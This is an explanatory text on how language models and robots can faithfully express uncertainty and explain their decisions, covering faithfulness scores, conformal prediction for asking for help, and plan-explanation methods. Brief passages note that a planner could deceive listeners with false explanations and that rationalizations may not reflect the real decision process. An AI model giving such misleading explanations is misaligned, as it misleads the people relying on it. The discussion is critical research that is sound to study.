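A robot with a belief state can report its uncertainty faithfully by giving the number its planner uses, but a language model stores no such number for each answer. Researchers usually estimate its confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the main weakness of asking the model directly how confident it is is that its reply may reflect a learned style of communication.

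Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a score that compares the wording with the samples. The confidence *C* in an answer is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict it, and the decisiveness *D* is how certain the wording sounds, also from 0 to 1. For an answer with a single claim, the score is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

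Suppose a model states without hedging that Mike is in room 12, so *D* is 1, but only 40% of its samples agree. The answer scores 0.4. If the model had written "possibly", with a *D* of about 0.5, the answer would have scored 0.9. The researchers average the scores so that high-confidence and low-confidence answers count equally, which gives a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence about 0.5. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52, or 0.58 when prompted to express its uncertainty.

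### Summarising a whole distribution

A single hedge describes confidence in one answer and leaves out the alternatives. A robot's user who hears "Mike is probably in room 12, but he could be in room 14" knows where to look next. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) devised a measure, SelfReflect, to test whether a language model can write such a sentence about its own possible answers.

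Suppose somebody samples *N* answers from a model, A₁ to A_N, and writes a summary *S* of them. *B* is the next answer that the model will give to the same question. A reader who has seen the samples can predict *B* better than a reader who has seen only the question. The summary is ideal if it is just as much help:

$$I(A_1,\dots,A_N;\,B) = I(S;\,B)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because the summary comes from the samples, it cannot contain more information about *B* than they do, and the equation requires it to contain no less. An equivalent condition is that the reader makes the same predictions either way:

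$$P(B \mid A_1,\dots,A_N) = P(B \mid S)$$

Kaelbling and colleagues proved the same property for belief states. For an ideal summary, it means that the reader can throw away the samples.

Nobody can compute these probabilities over all possible sentences, so Kirchhof and colleagues replace them with a fill-in-the-blank test. They sample a new answer, hide one word, and have a second language model, the judge, predict the hidden word from the rest of the answer. The judge does this once with the summary in front of it and once with 50 sampled answers instead. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is ideal exactly when the two predictions agree for every hidden word. The SelfReflect score is the average distance between them, so lower is better:

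$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,W\big(P_J(B_i \mid S, B_{-i}),\ P_J(B_i \mid A_1,\dots,A_N, B_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

*B*ᵢ is the hidden word, *B*₋ᵢ is the rest of the answer, and *P_J* is the judge's prediction of the hidden word from *B*₋ᵢ and the question. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability, counting both amount and distance, needed to turn one prediction into the other.

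Suppose 30 of 50 samples put Mike in room 12 and 20 put him in room 14. The new answer is "Mike is in room __". With the samples, the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to room 12 and 0.4 to room 14. With the summary "Mike is in room 12", it assigns a probability of 1 to room 12, so 0.4 of the probability has to move to match the samples. With "probably room 12, but perhaps 14", it might assign 0.7 and 0.3, and only 0.1 has to move. Mentioning a room that is in none of the samples would also increase the distance.

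To check the measure, the researchers had another model write good and bad summaries of the answers to 1,000 questions. SelfReflect gave the good summary a better score in 99.8% of cases. This was an easy test, since every rival measure but one also got more than 90% right. A harder test compared good summaries with almost-good ones, which contained nothing false but left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect scored the good summary better in 94.2% of cases, while a language model asked to rate the summaries did so in only 47.9%. When both summaries listed every answer but only one indicated which was more likely, SelfReflect was less reliable, giving that summary the better score about three times in four.

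The researchers then tested whether models could describe their own answers. Four of the models were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The scores below are in thousandths:

| Model | One plain answer | Model describes its possible answers directly | Model summarises 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | 90 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 2.5 32B | 96 | 108 | 90 |
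| Qwen3 32B | 93 | 96 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | 104 | 89 |

When these models tried to describe their possible answers directly, their descriptions were a worse guide to those answers than a plain answer with no hedging. Summarising samples helped every time. The improvements look small, but there was probably little room for larger ones, since people who summarised another model's samples scored 90 and that model's own summaries scored 88.

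Results from one large model without special reasoning training suggest why direct description fails. For 36% of the questions, the model's reasoning led to a summary with several possible answers, although its sampled answers were all the same. It listed answers that somebody might give but that it hardly ever gave itself. Plain answers had the opposite fault, and for 46% of the questions they left out alternatives that did appear among the model's samples.

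These are open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may describe their uncertainty better. A robot built on models like these should sample several answers first and then summarise them. The delay may matter in a corridor, since sampling and summarising took the reasoning models 8.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 for a plain answer. Designers also have to limit the length of the summary, because reciting all 50 samples would get an excellent SelfReflect score. Like any measure of faithful expression, SelfReflect does not test whether the robot's beliefs are correct, such as whether Mike is in either room.

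### Training a model to hedge

Eikema and colleagues avoid the delay by training the model to produce the right hedge directly, a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 5,654 quiz questions. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other samples that did not contradict it. They then matched that share to a hedge using a table based on how people interpret such phrases, with "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, for example. Another model added the hedge to the sentence, and they trained the original model on the rewritten answers. The method does not require correct answers, because the training changes how the model words its answers and is not meant to change the answers themselves.

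OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. It also improved on two sets of questions from other sources, but its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. A version that output a number instead of a phrase scored 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong.

However, a high score does not guarantee a sensible sentence. The table translates any confidence up to 0.1 as "impossible", and the trained model used that word for about a third of the test questions. It would name a film director and, in the same sentence, call it impossible that this person directed the film. A user who hears "it is impossible that Mike is in room 12" will rule out room 12, even though the samples showed only that the model was guessing.

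Other researchers train for calibration, which does require correct answers. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) have the model list every answer it considers possible and assign them probabilities that sum to 1. For open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above". With this prompt alone, the average gap between GPT-4.1's stated confidence and its accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 28 to 10 percentage points. "None of the above" would also help a robot whose designers forgot a possibility, because the robot could assign some probability to answers missing from the list.

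Wang and colleagues then trained smaller models with a reward that depends on the stated confidence *c*:

$$r = y - (c - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1. Honesty about its accuracy therefore pays better than bluster. Nothing in the reward refers to the model's own distribution of answers, so the training could produce the engineer's corrected speech program, with good numbers that do not match what drives the robot.

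### Asking instead of hedging

A robot that is unsure what somebody wants can also ask. It needs a rule for when to ask, so that it can avoid mistakes such as delivering parcels to the wrong rooms without annoying people by checking every instruction. KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), bases its rule on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable probabilities into a list of options with a known error rate.

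Suppose somebody tells the delivery robot to take a parcel to the office by the kitchen, and two offices are by the kitchen. A language model writes out the possible actions as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability: 0.50 for room 12, 0.32 for room 14, 0.10 for room 20 and 0.08 for the mailroom. The robot keeps every option above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, but if several remain, it asks the person which one they meant.

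The cut-off comes from a trial run. The designers collect *n* earlier instructions for which they know the right option, and record a score for each: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly. If the designers accept an error rate of ε, they sort the scores and take the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 instructions and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the office by the kitchen, it keeps rooms 12 and 14 and asks, "Do you mean room 12 or room 14?"

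The guarantee is that the list will contain the right option with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

$$P(\text{right option is on the list}) \geq 1-\varepsilon$$

The proof is to rank the new instruction together with the 99 old ones by score. If all 100 come from the same source in no particular order, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and in that case its right option is above the cut-off.

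The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the model's probabilities, but better probabilities reduce the number of questions the robot asks. If the model always gave 0.25 to each of four options, the robot would meet the guarantee only by keeping all four and asking about every instruction.

The assumption that old and new instructions come from the same source is easier to break. If the designers collected their instructions in one building and the robot moves to another, or if its users start to phrase requests differently, the 90% is no longer guaranteed. The right option also has to be among those the language model generated. Kirchhof and colleagues note that conformal methods are less developed for language models than for classification, because the full range of possible outputs is not immediately available. Successful delivery also depends on the user answering the question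 correctly and the robot carrying the parcel to its destination.

The guarantee is also an average over all instructions, and users could easily mistake it for a guarantee about the times when the robot acts without asking. Suppose the robot asks about 50 of 100 instructions, and its list contains the right option every time. It carries out the other 50 without asking and gets 10 of them wrong. Its lists contained the right option for 90 of the 100 instructions, as guaranteed, but it was right only 80% of the time when it acted without asking.

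Longer tasks need a stricter cut-off. If a delivery takes five such decisions and each list is right with probability 0.9, the bound that Kyburg used for combining statements guarantees only a 0.5 probability that all five are right. To guarantee 0.9 for the whole delivery with the same bound, each list would have to be right with probability 0.98, and the robot would ask more often. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams. Each robot builds its own list, so users can see which robot needs help, and an unsure robot can ask other robots as well as people. The designers set the success rate for the team's whole mission. In the paper's experiments, the method planned better and more efficiently than related planners, and its robots needed help less often.

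With a question such as "room 12 or room 14?", the user does not have to guess what number "probably" means. The question leaves out that the model favoured room 12, which makes no difference if the user knows the right room. But when the porter is at the door, there may be nobody in the corridor who knows whether it is open, so the robot still has to look again or say how sure it is.

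## Explaining a decision that was computed from probabilities

When a robot chooses actions by calculating with probabilities and values, the calculation contains the true reason for each choice. The robot's designers still have to decide how much of the calculation to put into words, and for whom.

### Why the robot waits at the door

The delivery robot has a credence of 0.75 that the door is open. Its designers assigned a value of +10 to getting through and −20 to driving into a shut door. A detour always works but takes much longer, so its value is only 1. The robot also has time to look once more with its camera, which lowers the total value by 0.5.

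Going ahead at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. This is higher than the detour's value of 1, so a robot that could not look again should go ahead.

To value the second look, the robot works out what it would do after each possible result. The camera reports "open" for 60% of open doors and 20% of shut ones, so the chance of another "open" report is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the camera's errors on the two looks are independent, Bayes's rule raises the credence to 0.9 after an "open" report and lowers it to 0.6 otherwise. At 0.9, going is worth 7. At 0.6, going is worth −2, so the robot would take the detour, worth 1. The second look is worth

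$$0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 = 3.5$$

The robot therefore waits and looks again.

If a porter asks why the robot has stopped, "I think the door is open" would accurately report its credence but wouldn't explain why it is waiting, because it sounds like a reason to go. With the same credence, the robot would go at once if the penalty for a second look were more than 1.5, or if the penalty for hitting the door were less than 15. A better answer is "The door is probably open, but I'd hit it hard if it's shut. A second look is quick, and if I don't see that it's open, I'll take the detour."

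The last clause is essential because looking helps only if the result could change the robot's action. If going were the best choice after either result, the average value of going would still be 2.5, and the robot would lose 0.5 by looking.

The door problem is a small partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In an ordinary MDP the robot always knows its current state, but in a POMDP it gets only observations and must act on a belief state. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses a classic example with the same structure, the Tiger problem, in which the best policy is to wait to open a door until one is confident where the tiger is.

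### The shortest proof that an action is best

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, looked for the least a program can say that still proves its choice is the best one. They write the value of a policy as a sum over the situations that carry a reward:

$$V=\sum_i \lambda_i r_i$$

Here λᵢ is the number of times the program expects to reach situation *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the reward there. The program adds terms to its explanation, the most useful first, until they prove the case even if every omitted situation brought the lowest possible reward:

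$$\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i r_i+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i r_{\min} \;>\; \text{value of the next-best action}$$

It then puts each of the *k* chosen terms into a fixed sentence that gives the expected number of times and shows whether any other action does better.

One test program recommended courses to computer science students, using probabilities from the records of 14,000 students. The problem had 117 million states, but none of the 182 explanations needed more than two terms. Another program prompted people with dementia as they washed their hands, and its explanations needed at most six of 19 terms. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In one case the best action was to do nothing. The explanation was that this would lead to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times, more than any other action, and to a step without a prompt about 12.71 times. The second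 figure exceeds 1 because the program can earn that reward at many steps.

Khan and colleagues left POMDPs for later work, but their arithmetic also works for the door once the robot has computed the chance of each outcome of looking again:

| Outcome | Expected times | Reward | Contribution | Contribution if omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets through the door | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 | −9 |
| Takes the detour | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | −10 |
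| Hits the shut door | 0.05 | −20 | −1 | −1 |

If the explanation includes only the first row, the guaranteed value after subtracting the penalty for looking is 4.5 − 10 − 1 − 0.5 = −7. Adding the detour raises it to 3.5, which is more than the 2.5 for going at once. The complete explanation is then that looking again leads, on average, through the door about 0.45 times and to the detour about 0.5 times.

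This proof is valid but explains the decision poorly, because it omits the collision, which is the reason for waiting. The method already assumes the worst about everything it leaves out, so mentioning the worst outcome can never strengthen the proof.

### "Why not just go?"

Students who tried the course adviser kept asking why its recommendation was better than the one they preferred. Khan and colleagues therefore had the program fill in the same sentences for the student's choice too. At the door, this comparison would make the explanation worse. Going at once gets the robot through the door 0.75 times on average, compared with 0.45 for looking again, so the porter would conclude that the robot should go.

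A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action and not that one?". The useful terms are those that account for the difference in value between the two:

| Outcome | Going at once | Looking again | Effect on value of looking instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets through the door | 0.75 | 0.45 | −3 |
| Hits the shut door | 0.25 | 0.05 | +4 |
| Takes the detour | 0 | 0.50 | +0.5 |
| Pays for a look | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

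The items total +1, the difference between 3.5 and 2.5, and the largest is the collision. The robot can therefore answer, "If I went now, I'd hit a shut door one time in four. If I look first, that falls to one in twenty." If someone asks why it didn't take the detour, the robot should instead answer that it has a 45% chance of getting through the door.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into a constraint on the planning problem. "Why didn't you go at once?" becomes a ban on looking again, and the planner finds the best plan that satisfies it. The user can then compare that plan, which has a value of 2.5, with the original.

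*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) uses causal models to answer questions about each part of an MDP, including the features of the state, the rewards and the transition probabilities. A simple causal test is to change one part and see whether the choice changes. Lowering the penalty for a collision from 20 to 14 makes the robot go at once, but lowering the value of the detour from 1 to 0 doesn't change its choice. An explanation of why the robot waits should therefore mention the penalty and can leave out exactly how slow the detour is.

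### Correcting the listener's model

The right explanation also depends on what the listener already believes, even when the robot's reason is the same. A porter who thinks the camera is never wrong needs to hear that it sometimes reports "open" for a shut door, while one who knows this but thinks a collision is harmless needs to hear about the damage.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They objected that planners usually explained their plans in a "soliloquy", using only their own model of the task. Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks, drives and puts the block down. Someone who does not know that the robot may topple will see the tucking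 as a wasted step.

The program stores two models of the task, the robot's and the listener's, as lists of facts. It searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the cheapest one in the listener's model too:

$$C(\pi^*,\widehat{M})=C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

Here π* is the robot's plan, *M̂* is the listener's model after the corrections, *C*(π*, *M̂*) is the cost of the plan in that model, and *C**ₘ̂ is the cost of the best plan in it. For Fetch, it is enough to add to the listener's model that driving requires a tucked arm. The listener also does not know that tucking lowers the torso, but the program leaves that out because it makes no difference to this plan.

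If the listener later reads in a manual that the robot must crouch before it drives, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter, "monotonic" explanation, which stays valid whatever else the listener learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, this explanation is that driving requires crouching and that tucking includes crouching.

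They tested the method on three standard planning problems after deleting facts at random from the listener's model. In two of the problems, the models differed in ten ways. The shortest explanations needed one to three corrections, and the monotonic ones needed one to five. In the third problem, the models differed in five ways, and nearly all the differences mattered. The search slowed as the number of differences grew. With three differences it took at most 19 seconds, but with ten it took almost two hours in the worst cases.

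Every correction must be true in the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could deceive the listener with a false explanation that makes its plan look good.

The method also makes two generous assumptions, that the robot knows the listener's model and that the listener plans as well as the robot does. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps the same definition of an explanation, but other work questions parts of it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can tie for shortest, and that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) doubts that explanations need the plan to be optimal. For hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change, no algorithm can find the optimal plan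 in every case.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, removed the need for a stored model of the listener. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments, and it infers what the user believes from the user's question. Suppose the user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model looks for a mismatch in the robot's symbolic knowledge by checking, in order:

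- whether the robot knows this kind of object
- whether the action is in fact available
- whether the robot has located such an object in the scene
- whether an unmet condition blocks the action

If the program finds no such condition, it concludes that nobody has trained the robot to do this. The user can also correct the robot. If the robot explains that the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the program overwrites the entry.

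The researchers tested the system on a simulated copy of the robot, running each of 40 recorded situations three times. The system was always right about whether an object was missing from the robot's model of the scene. It was right about unmet conditions 78.8% of the time and about how to get a better view 78.1% of the time. Some errors came from symbol names. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4%.

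For comparison, Besch and colleagues gave the same vision-language model the camera image without the robot's symbols, and the model did considerably worse on every test. A camera image may show a cup, but it cannot show that the robot has failed to register it.

### When does the robot do that?

A porter who meets the robot every day may want a general rule instead of an explanation for each stop. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a method for stating such rules. The designers supply a list of yes-or-no concepts, each with a phrase that expresses the concept and a test that a program can run on a state. The system looks for a short logical formula built from these concepts that is true in the states where the robot takes a given action and false in the others. It then uses the phrases to translate the formula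 into a sentence. Hayes and Shah applied the method to hand-written controllers and to ones that had learned by trial and error, including neural networks.

With one look left, the delivery robot's best policy is to look again if its credence that the door is open is between about 0.49 and 0.80, go if it is higher, and take the detour if it is lower. If the designers supplied the concepts "probably open", for credences above 0.5, and "almost certainly open", for those above 0.8, the system could produce the nearly exact explanation "I look again when the door is probably open but not almost certainly open".

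If the only available concepts were "the corridor is dark" and "the door is glass", the best formula might be "I look again when the corridor is dark". That formula could fit every recorded case if poor light happened to keep the credence in the middle range. The porter might switch on the light and be surprised when the robot still stopped. Even the accurate rule leaves out how bad a collision would be, because the method finds the conditions under which the robot acts, not the values behind the policy.

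*From Actions to Words* (2025) has the same goal on a larger scale. It aims to summarize in natural language an agent's whole strategy and how the agent behaves in different situations.

### A navigator with several advisers

Some robots choose actions without calculating expected values. SemaFORR, a navigation program, uses a set of small procedures called Advisors, each of which represents one reason for moving. A few of them can order or forbid a move outright. If they leave more than one option, the others score each option from 0 to 10, and the robot takes the one with the highest total. Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, translated these scores into sentences. Their worked example has four Advisors and four possible moves:

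| Advisor and its aim | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| ElbowRoom: stay away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Convey: use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Explorer: go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

The robot chooses move 4, a long move forward. To decide which reasons to mention, WHY measures how far each Advisor's score for that move lies from the Advisor's own average:

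$$t=\frac{\text{score for the chosen move}-\text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Greedy and ElbowRoom both gave move 4 a 10, but *t* is 1.49 for Greedy and 0.71 for ElbowRoom, which scored two other moves nearly as high. WHY leaves out any Advisor with a *t* between −0.75 and 0.75, including ElbowRoom. The robot therefore explains that it moved forward "because I want to get close to our target", and adds a reservation from Explorer, that it did not want to go "somewhere I've been".

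The explanation uses the scores that determined the choice, but the filter can leave out an important one. Here it omitted the Advisor ElbowRoom, even though moves 3 and 4 would have tied at 12 without it.

WHY also answers "How sure are you?", partly using a measure of agreement between the Advisors. In the example, the robot says it is "not sure" because its reasons conflict, and they do conflict. However, the measure depends only on the total score as a share of the maximum, so the robot would still report a conflict if all four Advisors had agreed on a score of 5 out of 10 for a move.

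In simulation, Korpan and colleagues had the robot travel to 230 destinations in a large office, where it made 107,902 decisions. WHY took less than 3 milliseconds per explanation on average. By WHY's measure, the Advisors conflicted in 67% of the decisions they settled by scoring, but this figure may overstate the real disagreement. The researchers described their cut-offs for choosing phrases as ad hoc and had not yet tested them with people.

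### Telling the story of a route

People also ask robots what they have done. The CoBots, wheeled robots that carried objects and escorted visitors at Carnegie Mellon University, had driven more than 1,200 km by the time of Veloso, Selvaraj and Perera (2017), in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*. Finding out what had happened on a trip meant digging through logs. In 2016, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization*, proposed that the robots narrate their trips, with three settings to suit the listener:

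| Setting | What it controls | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; named rooms and corridors |
| Specificity | Amount of detail | One overview; a summary per floor; every stretch of the route |
| Locality | Part of the route | The whole trip; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |

The program labels the route with words from the chosen vocabulary, selects the part the listener wants, divides it into segments, and fills in a sentence template for each segment.

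One of their examples is a trip from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. For a researcher who wants every stretch of the whole trip described with place names, the robot lists seven steps: it left office 3201, followed the 3200 corridor, took the elevator to the seventh floor, crossed a bridge, passed the kitchen, followed the 7400 corridor and arrived at office 7416. For somebody who walked with it on the seventh floor and wants only distance and time, it says, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." Both accounts are accurate, but neither contains enough information to reconstruct the other.

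Rosenthal and colleagues generated narratives for 24 routes at all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and overviews between 10 and 18. These results show that the settings work, but not that the narratives match what happened, because the program worked from planned routes. If somebody had blocked the bridge and the robot had gone another way, a narrative of the planned route would have been false.

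An office worker who asks why the robot was late also needs more than a list of places. The robot would have to compare the trip with what it had expected and find where it lost time.

Later projects extended the idea to other kinds of experience. Zhu, Perera and colleagues had a humanoid robot describe its work in a kitchen (*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*), and Selvaraj (2017) added explanations of how a CoBot classified images (*Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*). *I Can Tell What I am Doing* replaces the templates with a language model that narrates the robot's sensor data and actions. In tests, the narration made recovery from failures more efficient.

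### Symbols as a shared language

All these methods need words for the parts of the robot's model, but a planner may use a simulator or a neural network whose parts have no names. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argued that such a system should still explain itself in symbols that its users already understand. They thought that making people learn the machine's own representations would be a poor future to design for ourselves, and that exchanging raw material such as highlighted images and recorded movements would be exhausting in any complicated task. They took no position on whether intelligence requires symbols internally.

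Symbols that a machine invents for its own planning do not necessarily help, because they may have no exact English name, as with symbol3. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want people to supply the vocabulary.

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of this kind. The user supplies concepts, with examples of states where each one does and does not apply, and the researchers train a classifier to recognise each concept. The user then proposes an alternative to the system's plan. The system runs the alternative in its simulator, and if an action fails, it looks for a concept that the action requires but that was absent at the time.

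Suppose a caretaker asks why the delivery robot did not just push door 12 open, and has supplied three concepts:

| State | Door unlocked | Light on | Gripper empty | Does the push work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caretaker's plan | No | No | No | No |
| Simulated state A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated state B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Any of the three missing concepts could explain the failure. The push works in the dark in state A and with a full gripper in state B, so it needs neither light nor an empty gripper. The robot can answer, "Pushing wouldn't work, because the door has to be unlocked."

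If the alternative works but its cost is too high, the system looks for concepts that raise the cost. In a modified version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system's plan was to jump over a skull, at a total cost of 20. If a user suggested attacking the skull instead, the system would explain that an attack with the skull on the left costs at least 500.

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations in the user's own concepts can easily reinforce what the user already believes. They therefore calculate the probability that each one is correct. In a simplified version with perfect classifiers, a concept starts with a probability of 0.5 of being a requirement, and it is present in a share *q* of all states. If it is present in all *n* sampled states where the action works, the probability becomes

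$$P(\text{required})=\frac{1}{1+q^{\,n}}$$

For a concept present in half of all states, ten such samples raise the probability to 0.999. For one present in 99.9% of states, a hundred samples raise it only to 0.525, because the concept would nearly always be present anyway.

The researchers tested the full method on *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, for which students supplied the concepts. The method found the correct requirement or cost in every case. For one failed plan, the correct concept was so common that its probability reached only 0.511, but the system had eliminated all the other concepts. In user studies, most participants preferred these explanations to a bare report of the failed step or the costs. The tests covered deterministic games and a few alternatives that the researchers chose themselves.

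The planner that avoided door 12 may never have represented "unlocked". The explanation is still about the model it planned with, and anyone can check it by running more simulations. It answers the caretaker's question about why pushing would fail, but it does not describe how the planner found its route. If the simulator is wrong about the lock, the explanation will be wrong about the door even though it accurately describes the robot's model.

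Sometimes the simulation eliminates every concept. For example, the push might work in one state with the door locked because the latch had not caught. The system then reports that its vocabulary is incomplete. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that it could highlight the relevant part of the scene and ask the person for the missing word. If a system knows more than its users, they may have no word for the concept either, and the system would have to teach it to them before explaining the decision.

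## What counts as a correct translation of a learned state

A planner's designers define the credences and rewards it calculates with, so anyone can check an explanation against them, but nobody has defined what a trained network's activations represent. Suppose such a network drives the delivery robot, and engineers find a pattern of activations that appears just before the robot slows down as it nears the mailroom doorway. When they suppress the pattern, the robot keeps its speed, so the pattern evidently contributes to the slowing.

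Engineers have to decide what makes a translation of a learned state correct before they choose a method of translating it. Researchers have proposed at least four standards, and which sentences count as correct for the same state can depend on the standard.

### What a person would say

Under the most lenient standard, a translation is correct if it is what a person would say in the robot's place. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues proposed in *Rationalization* (2018) that machines explain themselves this way. They observed that people often lack full access to their own reasons and give plausible ones when pressed, and that listeners accept these as some insight into the speaker.

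The researchers tested the idea on Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross lanes of traffic and a river of floating logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. From these the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules for which kind of remark fits which situation, and used it to generate training sentences. They trained a translation network to produce a sentence from a move and the board before and after it. In new situations, the network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched 17% to 20% of the time.

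In a second experiment, 53 adults watched videos of three robots that made identical moves. One gave rationalizations, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed the utility values it had calculated. Participants most often ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction. One felt that its remarks let them "get into" its mind, and another said it was like a friend.

Those remarks contained no information about how the robot had decided. The translation network's only input was the move and the board before and after it, so two programs that made the same move for different reasons would have received the same sentence. No program could have used the board after the move to choose that move. Only the robot that displayed its utility values revealed anything about its calculation, and it came last. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationalization need not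 reflect the real decision process, and they suggest adding other explanations when people need accuracy.

A porter at the doorway would probably say, "I'm slowing down in case someone comes out." Under this standard, that sentence counts as correct even if the network has learned to slow down for the metal strip on the threshold instead. A porter who believed the sentence would be surprised when the robot drove at full speed through a busy doorway with no strip.

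### The same beliefs in the listener

A stricter standard compares what a listener could learn from the pattern with what the listener would learn from the sentence. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, developed this standard for networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. Nobody can translate between these messages and English, so there are no paired examples to learn from. The researchers proposed that two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

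Let *z* be a message, *x*ₐ what the sender observes, and *x*_b what the listener observes. Bayes's rule gives the listener's beliefs after receiving the message:

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)=\frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'}p(z\mid x_a')\,p(x_a',x_b)}$$

The quality of a phrase *z*′ as a translation of *z* is the average distance between the beliefs that each produces:

$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\mid z,z'\big]$$

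*D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second for each possible situation, and averages these logarithms, weighted by the first set of probabilities. It is zero when the two sets are identical. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest *q*.

The same calculation works for the doorway if the engineers treat the pattern as a message. Suppose that in 100 approaches, someone is behind the door 20 times, the floor is wet 20 times, and neither is true 60 times. The pattern appears in 90% of the first group, 30% of the second and 10% of the third, or 18, 6 and 6 times. Someone who learns that the pattern is present should therefore assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The other rows use invented figures for how porters interpret three phrases:

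| | Someone behind the door | Wet floor | Neither | Distance from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's pattern | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Someone may be coming" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Careful here" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| "Someone is coming" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

"Someone may be coming" is the best of the three translations. "Someone is coming" names the most likely cause but is the worst, because 40% of the pattern's appearances occur in situations that it nearly rules out.

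A more conventional translation program would choose the phrase people most often say in the situations where the pattern appears. If porters say "excuse me" at every doorway, the program would choose that phrase, even though a listener learns nothing about the situation from it. A program that matches beliefs can choose a phrase that people rarely use.

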